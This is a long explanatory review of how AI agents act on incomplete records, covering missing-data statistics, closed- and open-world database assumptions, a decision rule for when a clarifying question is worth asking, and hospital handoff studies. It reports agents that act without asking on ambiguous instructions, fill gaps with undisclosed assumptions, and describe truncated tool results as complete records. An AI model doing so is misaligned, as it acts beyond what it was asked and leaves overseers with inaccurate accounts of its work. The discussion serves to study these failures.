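# AI agents acting on incomplete records: detecting gaps, asking questions and assigning responsibility

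## What agents are not told, and how records come to omit it

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that can take actions through software tools as well as answer questions. It can move a booking, send an email, run a program or place an order. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent more briefly as a language model that uses tools on its own, in a loop. The model gets a task, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step. The operator is the organisation or staff member who sets the task and keeps or supplies the records. A record is any stored information that the agent receives or can look up, such as a patient chart, a database, a ticket or a two-line brief.

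The people who keep records often know what is missing from them and make up for it without thinking. The omissions therefore do little harm until someone who lacks that knowledge takes over the work, and an agent usually lacks it at the start.

### What an agent reads before it acts

At each step, a model can take into account only what is in its context, the text that the surrounding software gives it. In a guide for engineers, Anthropic lists the usual contents as standing instructions, tool descriptions, outside data and the message history. Many agents load little at the start. They hold file paths, stored queries and web links, and fetch the contents when the task calls for them, using folder names and timestamps as hints about where to look. An agent can reach a great deal this way, but only what somebody wrote down or a machine logged. Anthropic also warns in the guide against instructions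 that falsely assume shared context.

A human colleague brings more background knowledge to the same files. *Context is Key* (2026), an opinion piece by the data analyst Mohan Krishna Mannava for INFORMS, a professional society of operations researchers, argues that companies built their data systems for people, who know that "revenue" can mean different things in different systems and that quarter-end figures take time to settle. An agent that reads the same table before the figures settle has no reason to treat them as provisional. OpenAI (2026), which sells agents, described a similar problem when it announced a platform called Frontier. It compared agents with new employees, who get onboarding and learn how the institution works, and said the agents that companies now deploy are isolated in what they can see and do. Neither piece shows how much agents miss, because Mannava offers no measurements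 of his own and OpenAI was selling a product meant to address the problem.

Part of what the colleague brings is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down and sometimes cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea in the 1960s: "We can know more than we can tell." A surgeon, for example, cannot dictate every small adjustment of the hand. Ewa Zborowska, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, gives office examples in *The knowledge your AI may never have* (2026), including how a logistics team reroutes shipments when two things go wrong at once, and whose approval really counts, whatever the organisation chart shows.

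An agent that asks good questions can recover the tacit knowledge that people are able to state, but little of the rest. Anyone in the office could tell a newcomer in one sentence whose approval counts, whereas the surgeon could not convey their touch by answering questions. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes senior engineers in software companies who must supply by hand the organisational context that agents cannot infer.

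### A blood thinner and a wound that bled

In this invented example, doctors stop a patient's blood thinner, a drug that slows clotting, for an operation. During the night, the surgeon tells the nurse that the wound has bled, but nobody writes it down. The hospital later asks an agent to restart the drug. The agent reads the chart, finds no mention of bleeding or any other reason to withhold the drug, and restarts it.

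The chart lacks one sentence, and it has no empty box where the sentence should be. This is an unmarked gap, a fact missing from a record that shows no sign of the omission. Many gaps are marked. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a manager who tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus". The payroll tool has required fields for an employee number, an amount and a reason, so the software can refuse the call until somebody fills them in. A hospital's ordering software could also have a required field for recent bleeding, but only if someone had foreseen the need for it.

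Hospitals have long worried that such facts get lost during a handoff (also called a handover or sign-out), the transfer of information about a patient, and of responsibility for the patient, from one clinician to another. According to *Tool: Handoff*, a training page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the information should include recent changes in the patient's condition, how certain the diagnosis is, and what to do if things go wrong. The receiver should have a chance to ask questions, and the sender stays responsible until the receiver acknowledges the transfer. The agent received no such handoff. The surgeon had told the nurse, but in the morning the agent took up its task from the chart alone.

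Even before agents arrived, hospital software could not account for facts missing from the record. Decision support software reads a patient's record and gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations, such as a suggested dose or a warning that a new drug interacts badly with one the patient already takes. It cannot warn about an allergy that nobody documented. PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer on AHRQ's patient-safety site, reports that more than 90% of US hospitals had electronic records with some form of decision support by 2017. But decision support normally leaves the order to a clinician, who may have heard in the corridor about the bleeding, whereas the agent in the example places the order itself.

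### Why the record lacks the fact

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, sorted missing facts by the reason the records lack them. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, consists of 43 planning tasks in which an operator holds facts that appear neither in the request nor in the records. The reasons, with examples from the tasks, are these:

- A standing rule that nobody wrote down. The staff know that their vans hold 60 crates at most.
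- A sudden event. One truck broke down this morning.
- News that arrived after somebody made the record. A hotel chain has placed an order for 600 kg of candy.
- A system change that nobody has entered yet. The grid company has a new limit on how fast a power plant may change its output.
- An entry that nobody corrected. A worker's certificate for routine nursing checks has lapsed, and the records still list the worker for them.

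The bleeding wound is a sudden event in this scheme. The reason a fact is missing affects how long the answer to a question stays useful. A van's capacity stays missing from every task until someone writes it down, so one question can repair the record for all later runs, whereas the broken truck matters only until the garage returns it. The reason does not determine whether the fact matters. In one task, a vehicle has to be back at the depot by 10:00, which changes the best plan. A second vehicle has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as urgent but does not affect the plan. The models that Tang and colleagues tested were only slightly more likely to uncover the facts that mattered than similar facts that did not. The researchers wrote these facts themselves or generated them from templates, so the list shows how records come to omit things but not how often each reason applies in a real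 dispatch office.

Records also omit facts that somebody withholds on purpose. Organisations restrict what employees and agents may see, either for confidentiality or because the job does not require it. OpenAI gives each agent on Frontier its own identity with explicit permissions. Mannava wants the limits built into the data, so that an agent could not use European customers' details for American marketing even if it tried. Such restrictions are often right, but they leave the agent with incomplete information. If a search for withheld facts returns an empty list instead of "access denied", the agent cannot tell that anything was withheld. If the agent asks a person for a withheld fact, that person may refuse, and may be right to do so.

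### Facts lost between the record and the agent

In the other case missing from the list, the agent requests a fact that is in the record, but the fact may not reach the model. A layer of code between the tool and the model, often called a harness, trims results to a set length before the model reads them. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured the loss in their own agent, which looks for the cause of computer faults in operating-system logs. Over 720 runs, the harness shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, even though the largest prompt filled under 6% of what the model could take. It always cut at a fixed length, so it removed whatever was near the end. Within the same results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in 4.7%. A log of the run cannot reveal the loss, because it records only what reached the model.

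How much harm this did depended on whether the agent could reach the answer another way. When it could, Sehgal and colleagues found that it made 28 to 43% more tool calls and still named the faulty process every time. On a larger recording, where the cut deleted the only list that held the evidence, the agent was right in none of five runs, compared with three of six with the harness repaired. These are very small samples from one harness and one model. Two of the seven agent frameworks they inspected also cut tool output by position.

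Every cut in that study left visibly broken text, which hints that something is missing, but often there is no such hint. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, describe a database interface that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, after which the agent reports on "the records" as if it had them all. They audited 15 scientific tools and confirmed 91 failures of this kind in 198 test cases, most of them in the interfaces and connecting code rather than in the agent's reading. They picked tools whose documentation already pointed to problems, so 91 in 198 is not an estimate of the general rate. Agents may not request the rest of a result even when it is available. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) examined the production logs of a product that connects coding agents to outside services and found no case in which an agent requested the next part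 of a result that had been too long to deliver whole.

Agents also lose facts when they summarise their own work. When a long task outgrows the context, a common remedy is to have the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. Anthropic warns that this can drop details whose importance only becomes apparent later. Facts can also be lost in handoffs when work is split among several agents. In one set of 554 subtasks that Sehgal and colleagues examined, 98 passed nothing on to the stage that wrote the verdict, where "nothing reported" looked the same as "nothing found", as it does in the chart with no entry about bleeding.

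### Missing, ambiguous and false

A missing fact is easy to confuse with an unclear instruction. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in a set of programming and database tasks that they deliberately damaged. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops", but nothing available to the agent defines "quick" in seconds. They class this as missing information. Another asks for "countries in the Middle East", which they class as ambiguous because different people would list different countries. The distinction isn't sharp, since "quick" is also imprecise. They also have a class for contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that then names southern ones.

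A careful reader could notice an ambiguous word or a contradiction because it is there on the page. The same is true of the false premise in an example from *RefusalBench* (2025), a question about a company's "Mars division" when the documents contradict the idea that it has one. An unmarked gap leaves nothing on the page to notice. Even when the damage is visible, an agent may not ask about it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes an instruction to find "the email from about Noah Patel's birth details", where the missing sender's name leaves the phrase ungrammatical. Several emails in the mailbox could have fitted, but Gemini 3 Flash forwarded one and saved an entry in a chart without asking which was meant.

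A false entry poses a different problem from a missing one, because a search for blanks won't find it. Suppose the evening nurse had typed "dressing dry" at eight and the wound bled at two. The agent would read a statement that was true when the nurse wrote it but false by morning. Tang and colleagues reasonably count uncorrected entries among their hidden facts, because the correct value is missing from the record. But to find the error, the agent has to doubt something it has read, and the natural check is the time of the entry or a second source.

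### Four responses to a suspected gap

An agent that does suspect a gap can look further, ask, act on a stated assumption, or defer. Looking further takes little effort and nobody else's time. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend one limited check, after which the agent either proceeds or hands the matter over. The check helps only if the missing fact is somewhere in the records. In the invented case, a search of the nursing notes for bleeding would find nothing, and the agent might take that as reassurance.

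A clarifying question is one an agent asks a person to get a fact it needs before acting. The agent should choose carefully whom to ask, because the person who assigned the task may not know the missing fact. For example, the surgeon or the night nurse could correctly answer "Has the wound bled since the operation?", but the day doctor who assigned the task might honestly say no and be wrong.

The agent could also restart the drug and write that it assumed the patient had not bled since the operation. The nurse could then object, provided she reads the note before the patient gets the dose. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's more often leave them unstated. In their example, a traveller without a car books a room based on a plan that assumes they have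 one but doesn't say so. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an agent that fills a gap without disclosing it leaves no log of the assumption and no point at which a person could have stepped in.

Deferring means handing the decision to a person instead of acting or asking for one more fact. Tests of medical models have often labeled both deferring and asking "abstain". *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) separates them because an agent that asks a question may still make the decision itself, while an agent that defers leaves it to a clinician. For the blood thinner, deferring to the surgeon would prevent the mistake even if the agent never learned about the bleeding, since the surgeon already knows about it. But deferring takes the surgeon's time, and an agent that deferred every order would be of little use to a hospital.

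Should an agent look for information it has not been given, how can it detect an unmarked gap, and who is responsible when it acts on an incomplete record? Theoretical work covers when a question is worth asking. Decades of observational studies and trials in hospitals cover how people pass on incomplete information, and newer evidence comes from experiments with agents and clinical language models, recorded agent runs and company surveys. The evidence on responsibility comes from incidents, malpractice claims and law.

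## Theory: what a record can reveal about its gaps, and when a question is worth asking

Statisticians and database researchers have studied missing entries since the 1970s, and both found that a record alone rarely shows whether an absent entry means that nothing happened or that nobody wrote it down. To tell the two apart, a reader needs to know how the record was made. Decision theory offers a rule for when the remaining doubt justifies asking a question.

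### How entries go missing

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused some of the data to go missing. The answer turns on what that process depends on, and statisticians now distinguish three mechanisms:

- Missing completely at random. The chance that a value is missing is the same for everyone. A ward's weighing scale runs out of batteries, and that morning's weights are missing for heavy and light patients alike.
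- Missing at random. The chance depends on facts that the record does contain, but among patients who share those facts it does not depend on the missing value. Doctors order cholesterol tests partly by age, sex and body mass index. If they go by nothing else, untested patients have the same range of cholesterol levels as tested patients of the same age, sex and build.
- Missing not at random. The chance depends on the missing value itself, even among patients whose recorded facts are the same. Doctors usually test for rheumatoid factor, an antibody linked to rheumatoid arthritis, only when they see signs of the disease, so patients with high levels are more likely to have a result.

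The scale example comes from a textbook section, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*. Beaulieu-Jones, Lavage and colleagues (2018) discuss both blood tests in *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records*. The name "missing at random" misleads many readers because such data can be missing in a very regular pattern. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that researchers had used the term inconsistently.

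Let R be 1 when a value is present and 0 when it is missing, and let O stand for the recorded values and U for the unseen ones. In general, the chance that a value is present is P(R | O, U). It reduces to P(R) when data are missing completely at random, and to P(R | O) when they are missing at random. When data are missing not at random, the chance still depends on U.

The mechanism depends on what else the record contains. Suppose the chart also lists the joint pain that led the doctor to order the rheumatoid factor test. Among patients with the same pain, the antibody level may no longer affect who has a result. If so, the data are missing at random. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues studied the records of 602,366 patients of a Pennsylvania health system. For each of 143 laboratory tests, they trained a program to use a patient's other results to predict whether that test's result would be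 in the record. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored below 0.55 for only 38 tests, so the gaps for most tests were not completely random.

A gap that follows a pattern can be useful to a reader. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) defines informative missingness as the case in which the pattern of present and absent measurements helps predict the outcome even after accounting for the recorded values. In one of its intensive care examples, the absence of an arterial blood gas test is mildly reassuring, because the test is invasive and doctors usually reserve it for patients in acute breathing trouble. In Rubin's third mechanism, the gap depends on the unseen test result, whereas this definition relates the gap to what happens to the patient. Hospital data confirm that the ordering of tests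 predicts outcomes.

The missing sentence about the bleeding wound fits this account. Nurses usually write down a bleed, so a chart that doesn't mention one is evidence that the wound did not bleed. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably nurses record bleeds. Suppose that 5% of such wounds bleed and that nurses record 60% of the bleeds. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 bleed, and 20 of those have no entry. The 950 who do not bleed have no entry either, so a patient without an entry has a 20 in 970 chance of having bled, or about 2%. If nurses recorded 90% of bleeds, the chance would be about 0.5%. An agent cannot tell from the chart which recording rate applies.

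### Why the data alone cannot settle it

More charts would not help the agent find out why some results are missing. Suppose 60 of 100 patients have a result for lactate, a substance that rises in the blood in severe infections, and 15 of those results are high. If the doctors chose whom to test without regard to how ill anyone was, about 10 of the other 40 patients would also have had a high result. If they tested everyone who looked unwell, perhaps none of the 40 would have. Both explanations fit every entry in the charts, including the 40 blanks.

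Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this holds in general. Any statistical model of an incomplete data set is the product of two parts:

f(O, U, R) = f(O, R) × f(U | O, R)

The first part covers the recorded values and the pattern of gaps, so the data constrain it. The second covers the unseen values and depends entirely on the modeller's assumptions. One can therefore take any model in which the gaps depend on the unseen values, keep the first part, and change the second so that the gaps no longer depend on those values. The new model fits the data exactly as well as the old one but makes different predictions about what is missing. A test can still favour one mechanism within a narrow family of models, but the result depends on having chosen the right family.

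Molenberghs and colleagues use a survey from Slovenia to show how much estimates can depend on assumptions about missing answers. A month before the plebiscite of December 1990 on independence from Yugoslavia, the government asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would attend the vote. Not attending counted as a no. Many respondents answered "don't know" to one or both questions. Estimates of the share of effective yes votes from nine models of the missing answers ranged from 74.1% to 89.2%, and even models that fit the recorded answers perfectly gave widely different estimates of the missing ones. The actual share was 88.5%. The estimates that assumed the answers were missing at random came close, which the researchers take as support for starting from that assumption. But this is one case, and the researchers could tell which estimates were close only because the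 vote was later held.

The result also limits what Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues could conclude from their predictions. In simulations, they found that gaps were usually easier to predict when data were missing at random than when they were missing not at random. Gaps in the 28 tests they kept for further analysis were easy to predict, and they judged these data to be largely missing at random. But a high prediction score shows only that the recorded values help explain the gaps, and the unseen value may matter as well. They acknowledge that nobody can prove data are missing at random without measuring some of the unobserved values.

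A hospital could estimate how often patients bled when their charts don't mention bleeding by taking 200 such charts and asking the night nurses about each one. The agent could then use that rate, which it could never have worked out from the charts alone. If nobody can collect such data, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* suggests what-if analyses, which repeat the calculation under several assumptions about the missing values. For an agent, this means checking whether its choice would change if the missing information were bad news.

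Another limit of statistical theory here is that it deals only with empty cells in columns that somebody set up, such as a lactate result. The chart in the example has no column for "bled since the operation", so there is no R to model until someone thinks of the question.

### Closed and open worlds

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes the closed-world assumption, which most databases follow implicitly. Under this assumption, any fact that one cannot derive from the database is false. For example, if an airline's database has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a user concludes that flight 103 does not go there. Under the open-world assumption, an absent fact is unknown.

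Reiter illustrates the difference with four teachers, a, b, c and d. The database lists a and b as teachers of student B. On the closed reading, we can conclude that c and d do not teach B. On the open reading we cannot, because either of them might teach B without anyone having entered it. The closed reading also requires far fewer entries. Without it, the airline would need a row for every pair of cities that each flight does not connect.

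Reiter stated that the convention presumes total knowledge of the subject, with "no gaps in our knowledge", and he thought that most applications met this condition. He was probably right about the databases he had in mind, because their entries help to create the facts they record. Passengers can't board a flight that the airline never scheduled, and nobody becomes a student at most universities without an enrolment entry. The closed reading is much less safe for facts that don't depend on an entry, such as whether a patient has a wound. When an agent moves from bookings to patient charts, or from purchase orders to notes about customers, the closed reading becomes riskier, but an empty search result looks the same.

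The agent that restarted the blood thinner read the chart as a closed world, in which anything not recorded is false. An open-world reading, in which anything not recorded is unknown, would not have worked either. The agent could never have concluded that the patient had no allergy, no pacemaker and no second operation booked for the afternoon, so it would have stalled on every order. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes both extremes as unworkable for large collections of facts, because the open-world reading can never produce a "no" and the closed-world reading produces a "no" where the system should take no stance.

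One compromise is to assume that if a record lists at least one item of some kind, it lists every item of that kind, and to assume nothing when the list is empty. The survey reports that this assumption often holds in large public knowledge bases. In a patient's chart, one recorded allergy suggests that somebody asked about allergies. The assumption would be unsafe for events during the night, because a nurse who recorded a fever at midnight may not have recorded what happened at two.

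### Stating what a table covers

A better compromise is for the people who know a table's coverage to write it down. Motro (1986), in *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing*, proposed storing such statements with the data. In his example, a database of music recordings is complete only for domestic record companies. The system can then guarantee that a search for Beethoven symphonies on CBS, a domestic label, returns every such recording. For a search for everything conducted by Toscanini, it can guarantee completeness only for domestic recordings.

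Later work made the statements more precise. According to Razniewski and Nutt (2014), in *Databases under the Partial Closed-world Assumption*, Motro used whole queries in a 1989 paper to describe the complete parts of a database, and studied which other queries must then be complete. In 1996 Alon Levy, who later published as Alon Halevy, introduced statements about part of a single table, which can hold even if other tables have gaps. Razniewski and Nutt showed how to decide when a set of such statements guarantees a complete answer. Their problem came from the Italian province of Bolzano, where each school entered its own data and the province used the totals to open classes and assign teachers.

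The definition compares the table that exists with an ideal table containing every true row. A completeness statement names a condition and asserts that every row of the ideal table that meets the condition is also in the real one. Suppose a hospital keeps this table of wound bleeds:

| Patient | Ward | Time of bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 4 | Monday 02:10 |
| Baker | 4 | Monday 14:30 |
| Costa | 7 | Monday 23:05 |

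The staff of ward 4 add a statement that the table contains every wound bleed on ward 4 up to 06:00 on Tuesday. An agent then looks up two patients who aren't in the table, Dunn on ward 4 and Evans on ward 7. Both searches would have returned the same empty result before, but the system can now return "none up to 06:00" for Dunn and "not recorded" for Evans. If the agent places its order at 09:00, the statement doesn't cover the last three hours for Dunn, so the agent can ask whether Dunn has bled since 06:00. The system can also report that exactly two patients bled on ward 4 in the covered period, but for the whole hospital it can only report at least three.

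A tool that reports how much of a result it has returned gives the agent a similar statement. The database interface that Singh and colleagues described did not report this.

Completeness statements depend on staff keeping the record up to date. If the night nurse on ward 4 forgets to enter a bleed, the statement is false, but the table looks the same as before. The safest basis for a completeness statement is therefore a routine that staff follow. Razniewski and Nutt describe research that derives completeness from documented processes, in which staff record events at a known later step. If a nurse on ward 4 checks every wound at 06:00 and signs for it, the signature is a good reason to treat the table as complete up to that time.

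The method also needs a list that could in principle be complete. Razniewski and colleagues give hobbies as a counterexample. Einstein played the violin, but no fact settles whether going for a walk or eating chocolate also counts as one of his hobbies. A list of all wound bleeds on ward 4 can be complete, at least once the staff agree on how much blood counts. But there is no complete list of everything the surgeon would want the agent to know, so no statement can declare one complete.

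Even a visible blank can be ambiguous. *Completeness of Queries over SQL Databases* (Nutt and Razniewski, 2012) discusses a school table with no entry for a student's class. The student may be taught at home and have no class, or the secretary may not have entered it yet. Standard databases use the same null marker for both. Nutt and Razniewski proved that correct reasoning about completeness requires separate markers when a table contains both kinds of null. On a paper form, a "none" box that staff can tick makes the same distinction.

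### What an agent can estimate without a statement

Where nobody has stated what a table covers, the data sometimes contain clues to gaps, the simplest of which is a count. If the morning summary mentions two events overnight and the chart describes only one, the agent can detect that something is missing and roughly where. The 2023 survey calls such counts cardinality assertions and describes systems that find them in ordinary text and compare them with the number of entries.

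Two lists of the same events can also be used to estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond this way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose nurses listed 10 bleeds in a month and surgeons listed 8, with 5 on both lists. The nurses caught 5 of the surgeons' 8, so if they caught the same share of all bleeds, the total is about 10 divided by 5/8, or 16. The lists contain 13 different bleeds, so about 3 are on neither. This works only if being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. If some bleeds are bad enough for everyone to notice, the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. The estimate also doesn't identify which patients had the missing bleeds.

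A program can also learn which entries every record of a given kind should have. Everyone has a birth date, so a missing one is certainly a gap, but a missing spouse may not be, because not everyone has one. One method in the survey infers the obligatory entries from the incomplete data. About 80% of the entries it marked as obligatory were correct, and it found about 40% of all obligatory entries. Methods that combine several weak signals, such as whether a list has stopped growing, did well on nine of ten kinds of fact but could not reliably determine whether a person had had more spouses than the database listed.

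An agent could use the same idea on charts. If nearly all surgical patients have a wound check at 06:00 and this one has none, the agent has found an unmarked gap in the chart. But most wounds don't bleed, so most charts have no entry about bleeding, and a chart that omits a bleed looks normal. These methods find omissions from a routine but tend to miss unrecorded unusual events, which are often the ones that matter.

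### The price of a question

When the record cannot resolve a doubt, the agent has to decide whether asking about it is worth somebody's time. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, showed in a 1966 paper how to calculate the value of information before obtaining it. The value is how much the information is expected to improve the decision. If every possible answer to a question would lead to the same action, the answer is worth nothing.

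For an agent with a possible gap, the rule needs four numbers. Let p be the probability that a decisive fact is missing, L the loss if the agent acts without it, q the chance that a question brings the fact out if it exists, and c the cost of asking. Assume that the agent avoids the loss whenever it learns the fact. Acting at once then costs pL on average. Asking costs c for certain, and the loss still occurs when the fact exists and the question fails to bring it out, which adds p(1 − q)L. The agent should ask when

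c + p(1 − q)L < pL, which simplifies to c < pqL.

For the blood thinner, suppose p = 0.02, in line with the ward where nurses record 60% of bleeds. Suppose also that the loss is 1,000 units, the question has a 0.6 chance of working, and asking adds a loss of 5. Acting at once gives an average loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Asking gives 5 + 0.02 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 13. The question is worth up to 12, which is more than the 5 lost by asking, so the agent should ask. With these values, the agent should ask whenever p is above about 0.8%. On a ward where nurses recorded more than about 84% of bleeds, p would be below that and the agent should restart the drug without asking. The right choice therefore depends on how reliably the ward records bleeds, which the agent cannot learn from the chart.

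The surgeon will usually reply that there is nothing to add. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden fact then falls by more than half, to p(1 − q) / (1 − pq), which is 0.008 / 0.988, or about 0.8%. Asking a second person with the same chance of success would now be worth 4.9 and cost 5, so the agent should stop asking.

The value of q depends on the people who answer. In the human sessions that Tang and colleagues recorded for Ask2Decide, 43% of the operators' replies to a wrong plan left out the decisive fact that made it wrong, compared with 7% when an ordinary language model played the operator. Replying to a plan isn't the same as answering a question, but the figure suggests that 0.6 is not too pessimistic a value for q.

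The same arithmetic covers the other responses to a suspected gap. The costs and chances for searching, stating an assumption and deferring below are also invented, to show how the options compare:

| Response | Cost of the step | Chance that it brings the fact out | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 0% | 20.0 |
| Search the notes, then act | 0.1 | 5% | 19.1 |
| Act and state the assumption | 0.5 | 20% | 16.5 |
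| Ask one question, then act | 5 | 60% | 13.0 |
| Defer to the surgeon | 15 | 100% | 15.0 |

A search is worth making because it takes almost no effort, but finding nothing lowers the risk only from 2% to 1.9%. Deferring the decision to someone else has a higher total expected loss than asking a question here, but it becomes the better choice as the stakes rise, because a question leaves 40% of the risk in place. If the possible loss were 2,000, the total expected loss would be 21 for asking and still 15 for deferring.

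So far, the agent has known what to ask about. Suppose instead that the same 2% risk is spread evenly over 50 possible facts, such as bleeding, a new allergy or a planned second operation, and that each fact needs its own question. Each fact now has a probability of 0.0004, so a question about it is worth 0.0004 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 0.24. No single question is worth asking, and asking all 50 would cost 250 to save 12. An agent without a good guess about what is missing should not work through a checklist one item at a time.

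The agent could instead ask one open question, such as "Is there any reason not to restart this drug today?", which covers all 50 small risks together. If the burden of asking is 5, the question is worth asking if it brings out the fact at least a quarter of the time. Open questions probably work less well than specific ones, since a busy person answers with whatever comes to mind first. But a question about a definite action gives that person more guidance than "Anything else I should know?"

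Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, instead value a question by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about what the user wants. They train a model on an approximation of this, with a reward of zero when the model does not ask. No one has to estimate the harm from mistakes to train the model this way, but the reward also ignores that harm, so a question that settles a trivial detail can earn as much as one that prevents a disaster. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, value each hidden fact by the loss that even the safest plan risks when the agent does not know that fact.

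The hardest term in the rule to estimate is p. An agent can often estimate L from the action and c from the person's workload, but it is unlikely to be able to read p from the record, for the reasons given in the sections on missing data and closed worlds. An operator can supply a rough figure from an audit or from past mistakes. Without one, the agent can calculate how large p would have to be for a question to be worth asking. For the blood thinner, that threshold is 1 in 120, and a surgeon could say whether that seems high or low for an overnight chart.

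### The case for probing

Under the rule, irreversible harm is the strongest reason to probe, because when the loss L is large enough, even a small chance of a hidden fact justifies it. If an agent books the wrong meeting room, somebody notices and moves the meeting, and the loss is a few minutes. But nobody can take back a dose, and a payment or a deleted file may be almost as hard to recover. Deng and colleagues want agents to ask before they use a tool because a premature action can lead to mistakes that cannot be undone.

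Another reason is that operators do not know what the agent lacks. They don't volunteer the missing information because they make up for the gaps without thinking, and some, like the day doctor, have not heard about the bleeding either. Only the agent, of everyone in the hospital, sees both what it has read and what it is about to do. If it stays silent, the omission may never come up.

This argument also supports having the agent state what it has relied on, such as a chart with no nursing entry after midnight. A statement takes less of a person's time than a question, because they don't have to reply if they see nothing wrong.

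### Objections to probing, and replies

Questions interrupt people. A surgeon who answers in ten seconds may need several minutes to get back to what they were doing, and an agent that waits for the answer delays the patient's care as well. The rule already accounts for this if c includes the interruption and the delay as well as the time it takes to answer. Agents can also reduce c by searching the notes first, collecting questions about several patients into one message, and carrying on with other work while they wait. The objection therefore applies mainly to careless questions.

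Habituation is a harder problem. With the numbers above, fewer than 13 questions in 1,000 bring out a hidden fact. Someone who has typed "nothing to add" several hundred times will begin to type it without thinking, and q falls for every later question, including the important ones. Once q drops below 0.25, asking about the blood thinner does more harm than good. The rule misses this because it evaluates each question separately, so an agent can ask too many questions even if each one passes the test. The rule should also count how much each question reduces the attention people pay to the next. In practice, this is a reason to limit the number of questions, have the agent ask them where pL is highest, and record how often the answers change anything.

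An agent's questions may intrude on facts that an organisation withholds for good reason, and staff may find it awkward to refuse an agent that keeps asking. Usually, though, the agent needs to know only how the withheld fact affects its task. For example, an agent that plans shifts can ask whether a nurse may work nights, without asking about her health, and someone who knows about her health can answer yes or no. Even a "no" reveals a little, and a series of such questions could reveal a lot. When the subject is sensitive, the agent should hand that part of the decision to someone who is allowed to know, and it should accept a refusal as final without taking it as a sign that no problem exists.

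Finally, even a good question can't elicit some kinds of knowledge. Razniewski and colleagues exclude knowledge about motion, scent, rhythm and touch from their survey because databases cannot reasonably hold it. For the surgeon's touch, q is close to zero, and so is the value of asking, but that does not justify going ahead. A person who cannot state a rule may still recognise a plan that breaks it, so the agent can show them a draft and let them object. If the surgeon could recognise the problem only with their hands on the patient, the agent should defer.

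Together, the replies support asking rarely, just before an action that is hard to undo, when the record covers things that happen whether or not anyone writes them down and the agent can ask someone likely to know. The objections are stronger when the task is routine and reversible and the people who maintain the table vouch for it.

### What developers instruct their models to do

AI companies have published rules on when their models should ask questions. In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI instructed its models to ask when a request was significantly unclear and a person was there to answer in real time. When the output went to a program, the default was not to ask. In 2025 OpenAI added that when a user's goals are unclear, agents should err on the side of caution and limit irreversible harm.

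In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic treats waiting as a real drawback. On long tasks, it wants Claude to look for ways to ask a person a question while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It also wants Claude to be especially cautious before destructive actions, because that is when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. This reasoning is close to the rule c < pqL with a large L.

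Under the two companies' guidance, an agent should ask mainly when a request is unclear or an action is dangerous. Neither condition depends on how complete the record is. "Restart the blood thinner" is a clear request, and restarting a drug after an operation is routine, so an agent could follow both companies' guidance in good faith and still give the dose without asking.

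## Observation in hospitals: what handoffs and patient records leave out

The rule for asking depends on how often a decisive fact is missing and how often a question brings it out. An agent cannot read either number from a chart, but hospital researchers have measured quantities close to both. Some recorded handoffs or interviewed the clinicians just afterwards. Others compared one part of the patient record with the rest of it, or with what patients reported. They studied people rather than AI agents, but an agent in a hospital would have to work from what these people say and write.

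### What the sender thinks got across

Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, studied paediatric interns (first-year doctors) at the University of Chicago. They asked outgoing interns to predict what the incoming intern would name as the most important information about each patient, and why it mattered. They then asked the incoming intern the same questions. Both could look at the written handoff while they answered. Over 52 interviews about 72 patients, the most important item was not successfully communicated 60% of the time, although the outgoing intern believed that it had been. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of items, yet both rated the handoffs highly.

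The interns worked under good conditions. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), they talked for 10 to 15 minutes in a room set aside for handoffs, supervised by more experienced doctors. Vineet Arora, one of the researchers, had found in earlier work that many hospitals organise handoffs much more loosely.

The 60% can include facts that were mentioned, because a receiver who heard about a fever but thought a drug dose mattered more would also count as a failure. Chang and colleagues measured agreement between interns, so we can't tell from their figures whether any patient was harmed. An intern who missed the main point of a handoff may have learned it later from the chart or a nurse. Malpractice claims, by contrast, start with patients who were harmed.

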